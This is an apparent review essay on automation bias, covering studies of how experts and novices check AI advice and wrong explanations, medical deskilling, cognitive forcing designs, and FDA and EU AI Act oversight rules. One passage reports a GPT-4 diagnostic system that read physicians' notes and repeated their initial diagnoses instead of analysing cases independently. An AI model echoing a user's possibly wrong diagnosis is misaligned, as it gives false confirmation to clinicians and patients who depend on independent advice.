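*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) asked people to find the best plan for a trip with help from an AI, given factors such as budget, travel time and means of transport. The tasks varied in how much information and uncertainty they involved. Studies of this kind typically count four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high. When the task was complex and uncertain, people tended to rely on the AI more, and less appropriately. Their trust in the AI did not change, which suggests that they followed it more because planning the trip themselves had become more work.

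In *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024), 256 people worked in pairs to make decisions with AI help. Greater complexity made the pairs less accurate. It also made them more likely to disagree with the AI, perhaps because each person had a partner as another source of answers. So complex tasks don't always make people defer to the AI, but disagreeing more often doesn't mean they have found its mistakes.

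Earlier experiments described by Salimzadeh and colleagues also had mixed results. In one, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people struggled to detect a model's errors when they could see more features, apparently because there was too much information. In another, by Tolmeijer and colleagues, complexity did not affect performance, because participants learned as they went along.

The clearest counterexample is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), which tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and they acted on false alarms 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the set of scenarios. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected how often they made these mistakes, although the researchers had expected more of them in complex scenarios.

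One possible explanation is that a longer list of drugs doesn't make a single warning harder to check. If the software warns that two drugs interact, a prescriber can look up that pair however many other drugs the patient takes. This explains the missed errors less well, because a prescriber who gets no warning has to check every pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of drugs. Another possibility is that people may have done so little checking at every level of complexity that harder tasks could not reduce it much.

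### When is a check worth making?

A simple calculation shows how expertise and complexity might interact. It assumes that a person checks the AI only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. A check is then worth making if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking will reveal the error, L is the loss that the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking. L and c have to be in the same units, such as minutes or dollars.

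In the table, the AI is wrong 20% of the time (q = 0.2) and an error causes a loss of 100 (L = 100). All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of finding the error (d) | Cost of checking (c) | Expected benefit (q × d × L) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 5 | 18 | Yes |
| Novice | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | No |
| Expert, harder case | 0.3 | 15 | 6 | No |

The expert gains 13 on average from each check, but the novice would lose 6 because he would take longer to check and would usually miss the error. So he is being reasonable, not lazy, when he accepts the AI's answer.

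On the harder case, the expert would lose 9 by checking, so she should stop checking too, which puts her in much the same position as the novice on the ordinary case. Checking would benefit either of them only if the loss from an error were more than 250 or the AI were wrong more than half the time.

Now suppose the case is so easy that even the novice has a 90% chance of finding an error, at a cost of 2. Both people should check, and both will catch most errors. If people follow the formula, the expert has almost no advantage on the easiest cases and none on the hardest. Her advantage is large on ordinary cases, where she catches 90% of errors and the novice catches none. **Expertise should therefore help most at medium complexity.** This prediction comes from the formula and the invented numbers, not from an experiment.

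The same formula suggests why experts may overlook wrong explanations of right advice. A birder who already knows that the bird is a Cerulean Warbler loses little by skipping a false sentence about its head. Let q now stand for the chance that the explanation is wrong, and suppose that believing a wrong one leads to a loss of 10 instead of 100. The expected benefit of checking falls to 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8, which is less than the expert's effort of 5, so she has no good reason to look for a mistake that she could easily find.

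The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. Finding an error may not avoid the whole loss, because a person who rejects wrong advice may replace it with another wrong answer, as Blake would half the time. Checking may also lead someone to reject right advice. The formula keeps q and L fixed, but an AI is likely to make more mistakes on harder cases, and some hard cases have higher stakes, so an expert may have good reason to check exactly when checking takes a lot of effort. Experts also sometimes notice a mistake at a glance, without deciding to look for it.

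People also have to guess the values, and they may guess badly. The 2026 review *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they became more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where they gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one. A clinician this confident will underestimate q and skip a check she should make.

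### Is the expert's advantage largest in the middle?

The existing experiments roughly fit the prediction when ordered by how hard their tasks seem. At the easy end, recruiting experience made no significant difference when people compared an algorithm's scores with short CVs. Radiologists had an advantage in the X-ray experiment, which falls in the middle, and specialists had none in the lung cancer study, which is at the hard end.

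This is weak support, because the studies used different people, AI systems and measures, and nobody ranked the tasks by complexity beforehand. The lung cancer result may not concern complexity, since even specialists can't reliably predict a patient's response. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting crime, arguing that no explanation lets people fully verify a prediction about an uncertain future.

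Other results fit the prediction less well. The bird photographs were hard even for the experts, yet the experts kept far more of their right answers than the non-experts did. Rare blood diseases are hard for most doctors, but haematologists did well on them from the start. These tasks may have been of middling complexity for those experts, but to test the prediction, researchers would need to fix the level of complexity in advance, for example with Wood's counts. Otherwise "middling" could just mean the level at which experts have an advantage, and no result could count against it.

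Even a clear peak in the middle of the gap between experts and novices might arise only because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, which leaves little room for a gap at either end. Suppose an expert's odds of catching an error are always four times a novice's. If the novice catches 2% of errors, the expert catches about 8%. At 33% for the novice, the expert catches 67%, and at 93%, the expert catches 98%. The gap is widest in the middle even though the expert's relative advantage never changes and neither person weighs whether checking is worth the effort.

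Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording whether experts check. If experts miss errors because checking takes too much effort, they should check less once a case becomes too hard. If they keep checking but fail more often, the cause is a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues mention a study by Cao and Huang in which people looked at the AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with them more. This is some evidence against people giving up, though they may have looked at the recommendations without testing them. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, annotations seemed to help radiologists on the hardest X-ray, which hints at a limit to the radiologists' own skill, though the advice in that study was always right.

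Differences in motivation make existing studies harder to compare. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. Most of those that found it used crowd workers or gave people tasks unrelated to their jobs. All four that didn't find it gave domain experts a task from their own work. These experts knew more (higher d) and probably also cared more about the answer (higher L). Comparing professionals with crowd workers can't by itself show whether knowledge or motivation made the professionals more careful.

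Knowing about AI doesn't seem to replace knowing the subject. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked with an AI on complex tasks divided into steps. Those who knew more about language models reported more trust in the system but did not necessarily get better results. Making the right decisions at the intermediate steps mattered more to their results.

### Few experiments vary everything at once

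A proper test would vary participants' expertise, task complexity and the correctness of the explanation in one experiment. The best-known studies each cover only part of this. Morrison and colleagues compared experts with non-experts and correct explanations with incorrect ones, but did not vary complexity systematically. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the size of a maze and the effort that checking required, but deliberately chose a task that needed no expertise. Salimzadeh and colleagues varied complexity and uncertainty in trip planning, where most adults have some experience and few are experts.

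Researchers seldom report how complex their tasks are. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju surveyed 127 articles on decisions made with AI, published between 2019 and 2022, and cited only three that had considered complexity when designing the task. They estimated from the task descriptions that tasks involved about seven pieces of information on average. Two years later, Ziadeh and Knoche found that only one study in their survey had reported its task's complexity. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed had tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for.

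They also warn that experiments usually test far too few variables. An experimenter may call twelve variables "high" complexity, but a hospital dataset can contain hundreds. If experts' advantage does shrink as complexity grows, an experiment with four, eight and twelve variables might not be complex enough to show it.

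## Do AI explanations change the knowledge needed to check them?

How well people can check an AI's explanation depends on what they know, and using the AI may change what they know. A learner can pick up a false rule from a wrong explanation, and an expert who leaves part of her work to a machine can get out of practice.

### What people learned from wrong explanations

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people in the US to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They chose this task because most people have little experience of it.

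Everyone read a description of each style and then classified 24 photographs, the first six and last six alone. For the middle twelve, they were randomly assigned to four groups of 40. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was always right. One of these three saw only the advice, one also saw a correct written explanation, and one also saw an incorrect one.

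The wrong explanations described features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to a different style. For example, an explanation might cite a symmetrical front as a sign of Art Deco when it is more typical of Georgian buildings. Participants could not catch this mistake just by looking at the building. They had to know which features went with which style or, during the middle stage, reopen the descriptions and check.

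The researchers measured procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing facts about it) by the share of photographs that each person classified correctly without help. At the end, participants also described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders.

The first column of the table is worked out from the published gains between the first and last stages.

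| | Alone, before | Middle stage | Alone, after | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

In the middle stage, where the AI's advice was always right, people given wrong explanations rejected it 14.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people given right ones, a difference of 6.5 percentage points (p = .021). Yet the two groups reported almost the same trust in the AI, which suggests that the wrong explanations did not make people much more suspicious of it in general.

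When participants later worked alone, those who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .085), and most of it existed before anyone had seen an explanation, when the groups were already almost seven points apart. The group that saw correct explanations improved by 13.7 points and the other by 11.2, a difference of six answers out of 240.

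Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong explanations impaired procedural knowledge, partly because the group that saw them lost the most accuracy when the AI was removed. But that group's accuracy fell by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for people who had seen advice without explanations. Anyone who loses perfect advice will probably do worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wrong explanations made people worse at classifying buildings. The group that saw them even did 12 points better at the end than the group that never had AI, probably because they learned something from the twelve correctly labelled photographs, whatever the explanations said.

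The written descriptions are better evidence that people learned something false. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only the advice (p = .046), but did not differ significantly from the other two groups. Some people may have learned to recognise the styles from the labelled photographs while forming false ideas about what defines them. They would then notice a wrong answer, but not a wrong explanation of a correct answer.

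### Does understanding fall in step with correctness?

The explanations in the architecture experiment were either right or wrong. In their experiment with artificial charts, Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were, meaning how faithfully they described the way the AI decides.

Each chart showed a jagged line. The simulated AI assigned the chart to Class A if one particular stretch of the line contained a peak and to Class B if it contained a valley. Other random peaks and valleys made the important one hard to find, so the explanation highlighted it. One group saw the highlighting in exactly the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 charts with feedback, then for 20 more without. The researchers measured understanding by accuracy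 on the second set.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive (p = .059). Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do little extra harm.

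The results also fit a steadier decline. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, over the two steps down to 70% correctness. By then people were close to guessing and accuracy could fall only about four points further, so it had to level off. That may be the only reason understanding stopped falling.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness seems mainly to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all.

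Many people did not realise they had failed. In the 55% group, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, but only two people could name the pattern it used and 33 named a wrong one, even though they had received feedback on 20 charts. However, every group saw some kind of highlighting, so we don't know whether misplaced highlighting is worse than none.

### Why a false rule matters most to a learner

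If the AI wrongly says that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head, a novice who doesn't notice the error may start using a grey head to identify the species. If the AI later shows him another Cerulean Warbler and correctly describes its head as blue, he may think that explanation is wrong.

Someone who knows nothing about warblers can't tell right explanations from wrong ones, so their sensitivity (d′) is about 0, but someone who firmly believes a false rule can do worse than guessing (a d′ below 0) because they find wrong explanations more convincing than right ones.

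When an AI's answer is correct, people may be more likely to keep believing a false rule in its explanation. If a novice looks up a bird's name and finds that the AI was correct, he has more reason to believe its explanation too. Feedback on the answer would expose the false rule only once he used it himself and misidentified a bird.

A learner might also notice a false rule if most of the AI's other explanations contradict it. The group given wrong explanations in the architecture experiment couldn't do this because it saw no right ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest testing a more realistic mixture of right and wrong explanations. An occasional error might then do less harm because the right explanations outnumber it, or more harm because people have learned to trust the AI.

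Correcting a false rule can be hard. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which false information kept distorting people's thinking after it was corrected. They also describe a medical diagnosis study by Vicente and Matute in which people adopted an AI's pattern of errors and became less able to do the task themselves. That study tested wrong advice rather than wrong explanations.

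None of these experiments tested whether people who learn a false rule become worse at catching wrong explanations later. The last stage of the architecture experiment used photographs and no AI. To test this, it would have needed to have participants judge a mix of right and wrong explanations.

### Do experts get out of practice?

An experienced doctor is less likely than a novice to adopt a false rule, because it would conflict with what she knows. But she often checks an AI by comparing its answer with her own, which may become less reliable if she gets out of practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

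The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The software gave no reasons for its marks. **The study is therefore about loss of practice and provides no evidence about wrong explanations.**

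The centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

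#### Other possible causes

The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so other changes may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 (including those with AI) in the second. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent examining each bowel.

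Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if their early rates were partly luck. The result also depends heavily on five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant.

The detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be chance. If it is real, either the software didn't make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

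Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the doctors in the comparison group would already have lost some skill.

#### Replies and newer studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in a letter with the same title, one of several the journal published that December. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a machine reliably does it and turn their attention to something else. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong.

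In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees may never develop an expert's way of searching the bowel. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over a shorter distance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses.

Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence that medical AI erodes skills, and two further colonoscopy studies found no overall decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

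| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's final rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start mostly because of which doctors performed the most colonoscopies in that period. After the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). AI seems to have helped these doctors while they used it, without improving or worsening their own skills.

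The study doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

The timing of the measurements may explain why the results in Norway and Poland differed. When researchers measured the doctors' work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the main problem may be that doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help, rather than that they forget how to find polyps.

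A three-year study at a single centre fits this idea less well, because its doctors kept using AI for some patients but not others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before AI arrived continued to improve even when they worked without it, while weaker doctors showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. The study also left out patients examined by novices, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

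## What helps people with different levels of expertise catch wrong explanations?

An expert can keep her judgment in practice by answering before she sees the AI's advice. A novice who does the same at least has an answer to compare with the advice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that stops people from accepting advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

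### Answering before seeing the AI

The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), analysed data from 199 online workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

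The explanation included a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list lacked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, because the AI had not recognised it. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have caught the mistake. The table shows which ingredient people chose in these cases.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
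| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations, but people who had it still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting half a minute.

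Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57% compared with 56%), so people must have lost about as much accuracy when the advice was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that they accepted right advice about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On these figures, forcing made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5) and less willing to accept advice of either kind (c rises from about −0.5 to −0.2).

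Forcing led to similar gains in spotting the ingredient the AI had missed, whether or not people enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The share who spotted it rose from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mostly helps people high in the trait, which is true for the whole task, including finding the best replacement. The experiment didn't measure participants' knowledge of nutrition, so it can't show whether forcing helps experts.

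In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding but no reasons. The table covers the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree, where the right answer is most certain.

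| | AI shown immediately | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it a little less often, whether it was right or wrong. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2 in both conditions, so answering first didn't make them better at spotting errors. The four-point gain on wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

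These radiologists changed their answer only about 5% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. Reluctance to change a first answer may be a serious drawback for experts, who already tend to give advice too little weight. Time was less of a problem, since both groups spent about three minutes on each X-ray.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians, almost all in internal medicine, with an AI going either before or after them. The AI, a version of GPT-4, produced its own diagnoses and then summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with ordinary reference materials. Neither the order nor the physicians' years of experience made a significant difference. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial measured how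 much good advice helped rather than who caught bad advice.

The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could read what the physician had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI may therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis and give reasons for it, which is the false confirmation described earlier. Recording the physician's first answer where the model can't read it would avoid this.

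Other tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

One possible reason is that cognitive forcing gives people time to think but no new evidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that these designs still explain only the AI's recommendation. If a doctor suspects heart failure but the AI's diagnosis is pneumonia, the doctor sees reasons to diagnose pneumonia and nothing about heart failure. The paper proposes designing decision support around the possibilities the person is considering.

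### Giving people something to check

The maze experiments showed that explanations help more reliably when they are easy to verify than when they only give reasons. They also need to be fairly complete. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but not as much as showing all of it.

Novices might catch more wrong explanations if they could check them by making a comparison instead of relying on domain knowledge. In the bird experiment, species labels on the three example pictures would have let anyone see when the pictures showed a different bird from the one the AI had named. Similarly, a sentence about a grey head could come with a labelled reference photograph of a Cerulean Warbler.

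Labels wouldn't help people catch every error. When the AI named the wrong bird and all three pictures showed the species it named, labels would have made the wrong answer look even better supported. Only a comparison with similar species would help in that case, and a novice might still miss the difference. Nobody appears to have tested labelled and unlabelled examples on experts and novices in the same experiment.

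Pairing text with a saliency map partly applies the same idea, because the map shows the reader where to look. Kayser and colleagues found that adding maps reduced the over-reliance caused by text alone. Most of their participants were not specialist radiologists, so we don't know whether experts would benefit too.

People's preferences are a poor guide for choosing among these designs. When the advice in the meal experiment was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

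### Changing the tone

If novices accept too much advice and experts too little, addressing them differently might help. Calisto and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists with different amounts of experience written explanations of mammograms, some more assertive than others. They concluded that an AI should adapt its tone to the clinician's experience.

Tone had no significant effect on reliance in the bird experiment, which differences between the two studies could explain. Morrison and colleagues point out that Calisto and colleagues mainly analysed the radiologists' performance and did not record their answers before showing them the AI's advice. If the AI is usually right, a tone that makes people more willing to accept its advice will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at noticing its errors. The radiologists were also doing their own job, whereas the birders read single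 vague sentences about photographs chosen by someone else.

Tone could help people catch errors if, for instance, the wording became tentative when the AI was more likely to be wrong. Matching the tone to the reader's experience doesn't help in this way, because a junior doctor would get the same tone whether the explanation was right or wrong.

### Training people on a system's typical errors

Many AI systems repeat the same kinds of mistake, and people could learn to recognise them. For example, the clinicians who saw the biased pneumonia model's saliency maps might have learned from a short lesson that colour on the bones meant the model was using age. A novice could learn this sign too, since recognising a collarbone takes far less knowledge than diagnosing pneumonia.

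No published trial seems to have compared people trained on a system's typical errors with people who lacked that training. The closest evidence is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of physicians with general AI training that had no untrained comparison group. After statistical adjustment, planted errors lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

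Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built application.

Training on errors might also teach people to reject everything if the course shows only failures. In the insect experiment, experienced people who saw all the system's mistakes first continued to distrust it after it improved. A fair test of training would therefore need to include right explanations as well as wrong ones. Otherwise, a trained group that flagged more of everything would seem to have learned to detect errors. The test would also need some kinds of errors that the course hadn't covered.

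### A junior uses the AI and a senior reviews

An organisation can assign checking to the people who are best at it, rather than trying to make everyone better at it. Junior staff, whom AI tends to help most, work with the AI, and a senior colleague reviews the results. Some users of wildlife identification software already work this way, but no trial seems to have tested this arrangement directly.

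How well this works depends on how many cases the senior reviews and how independently she judges them. In an invented example, a junior handles 1,000 cases, and the AI gives a wrong explanation in 100 of them. The junior catches 20 of these errors. The senior would catch 60% of the remaining 80 if she formed her own view first, but only 30% if she read the AI's explanation first.

| What the senior does | Errors she sees | Errors she catches | Errors left |
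|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case, own view first | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Reviews every case, AI's explanation first | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Reviews a random 10%, own view first | 8 | about 5 | about 75 |

In this example, reading the explanation first halves the benefit of the review. The size of the real loss is unknown, but experiments suggest there is one. The veterinary radiologists agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's output from the start (0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they answered first (0.49). As with the lung cancer doctors, a senior and a junior who have seen the same output may agree only because both followed it.

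A senior reviewer who never sees the AI's explanation can't catch a false statement in it. If the AI correctly identifies a Cerulean Warbler but wrongly describes its head as grey, she will approve the name, and her junior colleague will go on believing the description. She should therefore judge the case herself first, then look at her colleague's answer, and then read the AI's explanation.

When a senior reviews only a small sample of patients' cases, nearly all the errors remain, however good the senior is, because most are outside the sample. The review can still show how often the AI and the junior make mistakes, which may be useful.

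Organisations often let juniors decide which cases to pass on to a senior. Juniors will pass on the cases they doubt, so seniors don't get the chance to correct the most dangerous errors, which are the ones juniors accept without doubt. AI may also make juniors less likely to ask for help. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, a study of wrist injuries, physicians who used AI chose to consult a senior doctor in 11% of cases, compared with 21% for those without it. The difference was not significant (p = .25), and the AI group's diagnoses were at least as accurate, so fewer consultations may have been reasonable.

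Recording a first answer could add to this problem. When the veterinary radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had recorded a first answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. One solution is to automatically send the senior every case where the junior's first answer differs from the AI's. The senior would also need a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, because the junior and the AI can make the same mistake.

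Cases can also be divided by how confident the AI and the clinician are. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on the study of 227 radiologists described earlier. The AI would handle the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's help only when they were unsure. This would reduce the harm from uncertain advice, but nobody would check the cases where the AI was confident and wrong.

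Withholding advice may also suit experts better than novices. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that it spares people who consider themselves experts from having to decide whether to trust the AI. People who don't consider themselves experts would still have to decide, and would also have to work out why the AI gave no advice.

### What the FDA's guidance assumes

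In the United States, whether AI software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is final but not legally binding. According to a transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

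Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment. It must also let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

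Under the first criterion, software that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin remains a regulated device, however well it explains its results. The exemption matters more for systems that work from written records, like the language models in several of the diagnosis experiments.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it uses, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note any missing or unexpected data. The FDA tells developers to avoid overloading the reader, and says that some may need to test whether users can follow the information.

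The guidance addresses automation bias, including both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version of the guidance, notes that the FDA cited only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias.

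The experiments suggest that people can miss wrong explanations even when they have enough time. Planted errors misled the AI-trained physicians even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case.

The fourth criterion also depends on what the software is meant to make possible, which differs from what professionals actually do. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues comes close to testing this, because physicians could read the guideline passages behind a language model's answer. They usually rejected a wrong answer when the passages looked weak, but often accepted it when at least one passage seemed to support it.

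In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often when it gave a list than when it gave a single diagnosis, though the wrong answers in the two formats were not always for the same cases. The FDA, by contrast, treats a list of options as a form of support that preserves the professional's judgment.

Finally, the FDA guidance asks developers to name the intended user and write for that person's level of training. This is sensible, since radiologists and emergency physicians differ in what they can check. But a doctor can understand an explanation and still lack the skill to see that it is false. To measure that skill, developers would have to show intended users wrong explanations and count how many they caught, which the FDA doesn't ask them to do.

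### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they must be able to remain aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

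These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The industry federation Leaseurope gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. In the Act as first adopted, the second group included many medical devices.

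Article 14 is more demanding than the FDA's exemption in one respect, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, not only review its reasons. But it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. It also relies partly on awareness, which the trial of AI-trained physicians suggests is not enough.

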